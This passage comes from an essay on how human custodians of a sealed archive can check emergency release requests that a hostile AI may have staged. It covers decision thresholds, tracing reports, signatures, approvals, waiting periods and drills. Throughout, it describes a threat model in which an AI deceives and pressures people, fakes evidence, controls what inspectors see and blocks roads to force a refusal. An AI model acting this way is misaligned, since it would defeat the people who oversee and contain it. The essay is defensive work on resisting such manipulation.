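Checking in person need not be difficult, as the inspection of Carlisle Bridge showed, but it is not always enough. A custodian whose lights have gone out knows that the power has failed, but not whether the AI cut it. The release condition is even harder to check, because an AI that still controlled the machines at the rebuilding site might also control what an inspector saw on their screens.

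## Defences against influence through third parties, and what they cost

No defence will make the custodians certain that an emergency is real, and every check uses time or people they may not have. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how sure they need to be before opening the archive.

### How sure is sure enough

Let *p* be the chance that the release condition is truly met, *F* the harm of a wrongful release and *R* the harm of a wrongful refusal. Opening does harm only if the condition is not met, so its expected harm is (1 − p)F. Refusing does harm only if the condition is met, so its expected harm is pR. The custodians should therefore open when

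(1 − p)F < pR

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than

p* = F/(F + R)

p* is 0.9 if a wrongful release would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and 0.5 if the two harms are equal.

That difference greatly affects how strong the evidence must be. Suppose again that a staged emergency is ten times as likely as a true one. To reach 0.9, the custodians need an observation 90 times as likely in a true emergency as in a staged one, but to reach 0.5 they need one only ten times as likely.

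Nobody can measure *F* and *R* exactly, and an attacker can try to change the custodians' estimates. A message about dying patients makes refusal look more harmful. If it convinces the custodians that refusing would do as much harm as a wrongful release, p* drops from 0.9 to 0.5, although they have learned nothing about whether the emergency is real. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) advises analysts of influence campaigns to rate their confidence separately from the possible harm, so that weak evidence of something terrible leads to urgent monitoring rather than drastic action. Custodians could do the same by agreeing on rough values of *F* and *R* for several kinds of disaster before any emergency arises, though the values may be badly wrong for a disaster that nobody imagined.

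### Releasing a copy

The custodians can lower *F* by keeping two or more identical sets under separate seals and releasing only one. If the AI corrupts that set, the rebuilders can still get a clean one. ICARDA had a similar advantage when it withdrew its seeds from Svalbard in stages.

Releasing a copy instead of the original protects the archive against loss and tampering, but an AI that obtains the copy can still study everything in it. This matters little for software that is already public. But if the archive holds unpublished security tools, wrongly releasing a copy may do nearly as much harm as releasing the original, and p* stays close to 0.9.

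Each spare set of hardware costs full price. The archivists also have to make the copies before sealing the archive, because copying later would mean opening it. An attacker who can trigger one release may be able to trigger another, so the custodians should require higher confidence before releasing the last set.

### Release conditions that an attacker can read

With a release condition written in advance, custodians don't have to invent a standard under pressure. They can also cite it when they refuse, as Matplotlib's maintainers cited their policy.

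British missile submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. Under the 1983 procedure, a commander could begin opening them after an evident nuclear attack on the United Kingdom, or after four hours without any naval communications from the country. A crew cut off from everyone can apply this test, but an enemy who silenced the transmitters for four hours would meet the second condition without destroying the government.

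Someone may have staged a published condition in Paris in April 2026. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, reportedly settled bets on the city's temperature using readings from a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. Euronews (2026) reports that on 6 April the reading rose 4°C in twelve minutes, passing 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. One user who had bet on an unusually warm day made almost €30,000. After a second suspicious rise that month, the French weather service complained to the police about possible tampering. Online rumours blamed a hair dryer, but the cause is unconfirmed, and there is no sign that an AI was involved.

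Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that traders and independent meteorologists noticed odd temperature readings from a weather station, and technicians then inspected it. The meteorologists could spot the readings because they had other thermometers to compare them with. A release condition should likewise depend on several physically different signs in different places, such as hospitals that cannot open their records and a power grid that engineers are running by hand. Faking all of them takes more work and gives more people a chance to notice.

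This reply is incomplete, because a hostile AI could make the first half of the archive's condition true by actually destroying the region's backups. The custodians would then have to rely mostly on the second half, about the machines where rebuilding would start.

If the custodians kept the whole condition secret, the public could not tell whether they were following their own rule, and an attacker could still learn what to stage from a leaked copy without the custodians realising it. A better compromise is to publish the kinds of evidence required and choose the places to inspect by lot on the day of the inspection.

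When custodians rely on a trusted source, an attacker can put pressure on that source instead. On 10 March 2026 the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the market's rules an intercepted missile did not count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how people who had bet against a strike tried to make him change his report. They sent polite requests under several names, circulated a forged email in which he agreed to a correction, and finally threatened his life and set deadlines only minutes away. He refused, though according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) he was frightened enough to consider a revision. An archive whose condition depended on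 one agency's declaration would expose that agency's staff to similar pressure.

### Sending someone and tracing the reports

Engineers settled the question about Carlisle Bridge by inspecting it in person. Inspectors at a rebuilding site could not rely on what the site's screens showed. They would have to bring a computer that had stayed sealed since before the disaster and use it to examine storage removed from some of the site's machines. They could still miss malicious code hidden in a chip.

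The custodians should choose the inspectors themselves, because an attacker who sends a false message can also recommend someone to confirm it. Meeting people in person does not establish whom they work for. From autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm befriended staff of Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the impostors attended conferences and working sessions, helped to fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own. On 1 April 2026 the group behind them stole about $285 million. Drift attributed the theft to North Korea, but the people its staff had met did not seem to be North Korean operatives.

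Inspectors should therefore be people whom the custodians knew well before anyone had a reason to target the archive. This leaves few candidates, some of whom may be unreachable or unqualified. The journey may also be dangerous, and anyone who follows an old friend of a custodian may learn who the custodian is.

Tracing a report takes less effort. The custodian asks each informant who saw the event and how the news reached them, then asks the next person in the chain. This worked for Fabian when a journalist he knew passed on an acquaintance's request to change the story. The journalist did not know why the acquaintance wanted the change. After talking to Fabian, he confronted the acquaintance, who admitted placing bets and offered the journalist a share of the winnings.

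Scala describes a fictional campaign in which websites that resemble news outlets repeat an accusation and cite each other. A custodian who followed the citations would find the loop. But tracing is limited because some honest witnesses will not give their names, and because finding the first observer does not reveal whether someone staged what that person saw.

Isolation makes the other defences harder to apply. If custodians avoid the internet and most of the press to escape manipulation, they may depend on a few informants, whose information may all pass through the same briefing officer. Vetting the officer more strictly doesn't solve the problem, because an honest officer can still believe a false report and pass it on.

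A better defence is to have several informants with different employers, locations and news sources, particularly if each reports to a different custodian. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced AI from the most capable states, applies a similar principle to equipment. It calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product need not expose the traffic. People are harder to keep separate than devices, since two informants may read the same newspaper. Each extra informant is also another person who could reveal the custodian.

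### What a signature or an approval proves

Custodians can agree on codes and exchange cryptographic keys in person before any disaster, so that an attacker cannot simply invent a message from the recovery office. But an authorised sender can still send a false message in good faith, as the Hawaii missile alert showed. A disaster may also destroy the keys or kill the people who hold them, and custodians who accept only coded messages might then refuse a genuine request.

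The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records to pictures and videos. Each record shows where the file came from, how people edited it and whether they used AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the standard is optional, and that screenshots and most uploads strip the record out. After a disaster, most genuine pictures would probably reach the custodians without one, so a missing record would be weak evidence that a picture was fake.

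*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises advocates of the standard for sometimes overstating what it can do. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record's claims are true. If someone lit a fire outside the archive and filmed it with a signing camera, the video would still carry a valid record. The system would be more useful for checking that a video came from the camera of an inspector the custodians had sent.

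Requiring several approvals has a similar weakness. In February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, even though several people had to approve each transfer from the store of funds they attacked. According to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026), the attackers altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transfers. The cryptography worked as designed, but the signers saw a routine payment and unknowingly approved a transaction that gave the attackers control of the funds. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) adds that auditors had examined the underlying contract but not the approval page.

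The same false page misled all the signers, so having more signers look at it would not have helped. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) attributes the theft partly to the lack of an independent way to check what the signers were approving. An archive's custodians should each receive the order by a separate route and compare the wording before they approve it.

An approval should also cover only one specific act. European payment rules already require this for some bank transfers, where a customer's approval code works only for a particular amount and payee. At Drift, two members of a five-person council unwittingly pre-signed transactions that handed over control, and two approvals were enough. Ordinary transactions on Drift's network expire after about 90 seconds, but these stayed valid until the thieves used them. A custodian's approval could name the items, the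 destination and the date, and lapse after a day. If a storm delayed the shipment beyond that, the custodians would have to approve it again.

Crowell & Moring suggests requiring a majority of signers, such as three of five. The thieves would then have had to deceive a third person, which helps if that person would have reviewed the request independently. The extra signer would add much less protection if the same trusted trading firm could have persuaded all five.

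A second person also has to be willing to intervene. *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security* (2020) used proof-checking software to analyse a rule that two people must always be in an airliner's cockpit. The software first confirmed that the rule prevented an attack by a rogue pilot, but only because the pilot was alone in the model and the rule applied only when two people were present. After the researchers corrected this, the rule still had no effect on the pilot until they added an assumption about what a second person's presence would achieve. At the archive, that assumption fails if a custodian approves because two respected colleagues already have. Custodians could write down their decisions and reasons before they learn how the others voted, but then they couldn't point out each other's mistakes until later.

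### Waiting without helping the adversary

The thieves emptied Drift within minutes of taking control, because the system carried out instructions immediately. Crowell & Moring recommends a delay of 24, 48 or 72 hours between approving a major action and carrying it out. At Drift, such a delay might have given somebody time to notice the change of control.

Waiting is useful only if someone is checking in the meantime, but a good check can be worth the delay even when the custodians are already fairly sure the emergency is real. Suppose the harm of opening on a false alarm, *F*, is 9, the harm of never opening in a true emergency, *R*, is 1, and the probability that the emergency is real, *p*, is 0.95, which is above the 0.9 threshold for opening. Opening now has an expected harm of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45. If a three-day inspection would establish whether the emergency is real, and the delay does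 harm *d* if it is, the expected harm of waiting is 0.95*d*. Waiting is better as long as *d* is below about 0.47, nearly half the harm of never opening.

For a copy, *F* drops to 1 and the limit on *d* falls to about 0.05, so the longest wait the custodians can justify is much shorter than for the original.

An adversary that wants the archive to stay shut benefits from delay, and could send a new alarm whenever the wait was about to end. The custodians can limit this by setting an end date when the request arrives, keeping to it despite new alarms, and then voting on the evidence they have. PTI used dated stages in 2020 to keep anyone from putting off a decision about the root key. During the wait, the custodians can start everything that is easy to undo, such as sending inspectors and preparing a disconnected building for the copy.

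Allowing an official to waive the wait in an emergency would mostly defeat its purpose, because an attacker would describe every request as an emergency. If the wait ends on a fixed date, the attacker may be able to obstruct the inspectors until then, leaving the custodians to vote knowing little more than they did on the first day.

### Protecting custodians and their families

In December 2004 an armed gang took hostage relatives of two officials at Northern Bank in Belfast and forced the officials to help steal £26.5 million. Having a second official gave no protection, because the gang coerced both on the same night. Five custodians in different cities would be harder to coerce together, but an attacker needs only three of them, whether to open the archive or to keep it shut.

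France has had to protect people in a similar position after a series of kidnappings in its cryptocurrency industry. ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Investors Up Security* lists measures announced in May 2025, including priority access to emergency numbers, security briefings, and police advice on home security for professionals and their families. Bloomberg's *French Authorities Shield Crypto Execs As Kidnappings Rise* (2026) reports that the government was preparing more measures by April 2026, so the first ones had evidently not ended the problem. It is unknown how many attacks they prevented.

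Fabian's harassers gave details of his neighbourhood, parents and siblings. He went to the police and published an account of the threats, and Polymarket banned the accounts involved. A secret custodian could not go public in the same way, and might hesitate even to call the local police.

Secrecy makes custodians harder to find, but it also leaves them with fewer people to turn to once someone finds them. A small support team could help if each custodian meets the team in advance and the team has a police contact who can protect a custodian's family without knowing what the custodian guards. The team would have no say over the archive. This would partly shift the risk to the team, because its members would know the custodians' names and an attacker could target them instead. Even so, having nobody to call probably puts a custodian in more danger than having three more people know their name.

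Custodians also need a protected right to refuse. While a request is pending, the officials who oversee the archive should not be able to dismiss, replace or punish a custodian for refusing it. The root key's officers had only a weak version of this right in 2020, because PTI could have opened their boxes without them.

Custodians who honestly approve opening the archive need the same protection. After the Belfast robbery, police charged one of the two coerced officials with taking part, and a court acquitted him nearly three years later when prosecutors offered no evidence. Custodians who expect to be prosecuted only if they open the archive will be tempted to keep it shut even when the evidence supports opening it.

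The right to refuse also protects a custodian who is stubborn or has taken a bribe. Three such people could block a necessary release until their terms ended. An outside panel could review refusals after a fixed period, but it would then become a target for influence too. The planners have to decide whether bad refusals or pressure on honest custodians is the greater risk, which depends partly on how they choose the custodians.

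### What drills can teach

Drills with staged alarms let custodians practise these procedures, but the evidence on similar training is discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied an eight-month trial in which a Californian health system sent fake scam emails to more than 19,500 employees. The health system randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to none. Employees who clicked a link saw a lesson, or an error page if they were in the untrained group.

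Phishing training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1% to 2% of recipients fell for the least convincing emails, while more than 30% fell for some others. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing link, but they may already have been more careful.

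The type of training may matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of training studies, includes a 2017 trial in which mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about a request, worked better than teaching them more rules. The researchers tested this with one fake email ten days later, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit would last for years.

Custodians should have an advantage over hospital staff because they have one important decision to make and can spend days on it instead of seconds. They could also do longer exercises. Scala proposes one in which players receive a simulated campaign piece by piece and must state at each stage what evidence would change their minds, but has not yet published results from it.

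Some drills should simulate a real emergency in which the correct decision is to open the archive. Otherwise the custodians will learn that refusing is always right. The drills should also resemble the real decision, because manipulation that fails on one topic may succeed on another, as Google DeepMind found.

A realistic drill can cause an accident. In Hawaii, the recording that began the exercise included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". McGinnis recommended software that separates test systems from live ones. An archive could apply this by using drill codes that cannot open anything, but custodians who recognise a drill code will know that nothing is at stake.

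Drills also cannot show that the custodians are reliable. If they held one every three months for five years and made no mistakes, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Drills are better for finding particular faults, such as an out-of-date telephone number or an inspector who has moved abroad.

### "The AI is defeated and we need the archive today"

Suppose all five custodians receive a message with these words and the recovery office's correct code on a Monday morning. Ten news outlets report the same thing, and a video shows engineers celebrating at the rebuilding site. The custodians have set p* at 0.9 for the original and 0.5 for a copy.

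The custodians begin by comparing the message with the release condition, which concerns the region's backups and the machines at the rebuilding site. An AI can lose control of one site without being defeated everywhere. The message also doesn't say who tested the site or how. Bachmeyer considered similar vagueness in the emails to the OpenJS Foundation a warning sign. An honest official in a hurry might also leave out these details, so the custodians ask for them.

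One custodian calls the recovery office on a number agreed beforehand. The director confirms that she sent the message and believes it. The custodians now know that the message is not a forgery, but the director may have been deceived.

The custodians next trace the reports. All ten news outlets relied on the director's press release. The director had relied on a contractor, who had scanned the machines remotely. The video has a valid signature, but it shows only people who had heard the contractor's result. The custodians therefore have one source for the claim about the site, the contractor's scan, and it depends on computers that the AI might have influenced. They put the chance that the full condition is met at 30%.

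They set a deadline of Thursday and send two inspectors, chosen by lot from their own list. That evening one custodian receives a photograph of his daughter's school. He reports it to the support team, which moves his family, and he withdraws from the vote. Three of the remaining four must now approve, so any two can block a release. The threat has made a wrongful refusal easier, even though the custodian did everything right.

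By Wednesday night the inspectors have visited several hospitals and confirmed that their backups have failed. At the rebuilding site they have examined storage from 40 machines on their own computer and found nothing wrong. The custodians judge that these results are ten times as likely if the condition is met as if it is not. This raises the odds from 3:7 to 30:7, a chance of about 81%, which is enough to release a copy but not the original.

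On Thursday three custodians approve the release of one copy to a disconnected building at the site, and their approval lapses at midnight. If the message was true, the hospitals have lost three days, and people may have died as a result. If the AI planned all this and hid where the inspectors did not look, it may be able to study or corrupt the copy, but the original is still sealed.

If the message had instead urged the custodians to keep the archive shut because the AI was still active, they would still have to trace and inspect the claim. The Thursday deadline would matter more, because an attacker who wanted a refusal would gain from every day they spent checking. If the inspectors could not reach the site by then, the custodians would still be at 30%, and by their own rule they would refuse even a copy. An AI that wanted a refusal could therefore get one without persuading anyone if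 it could close the roads for three days.
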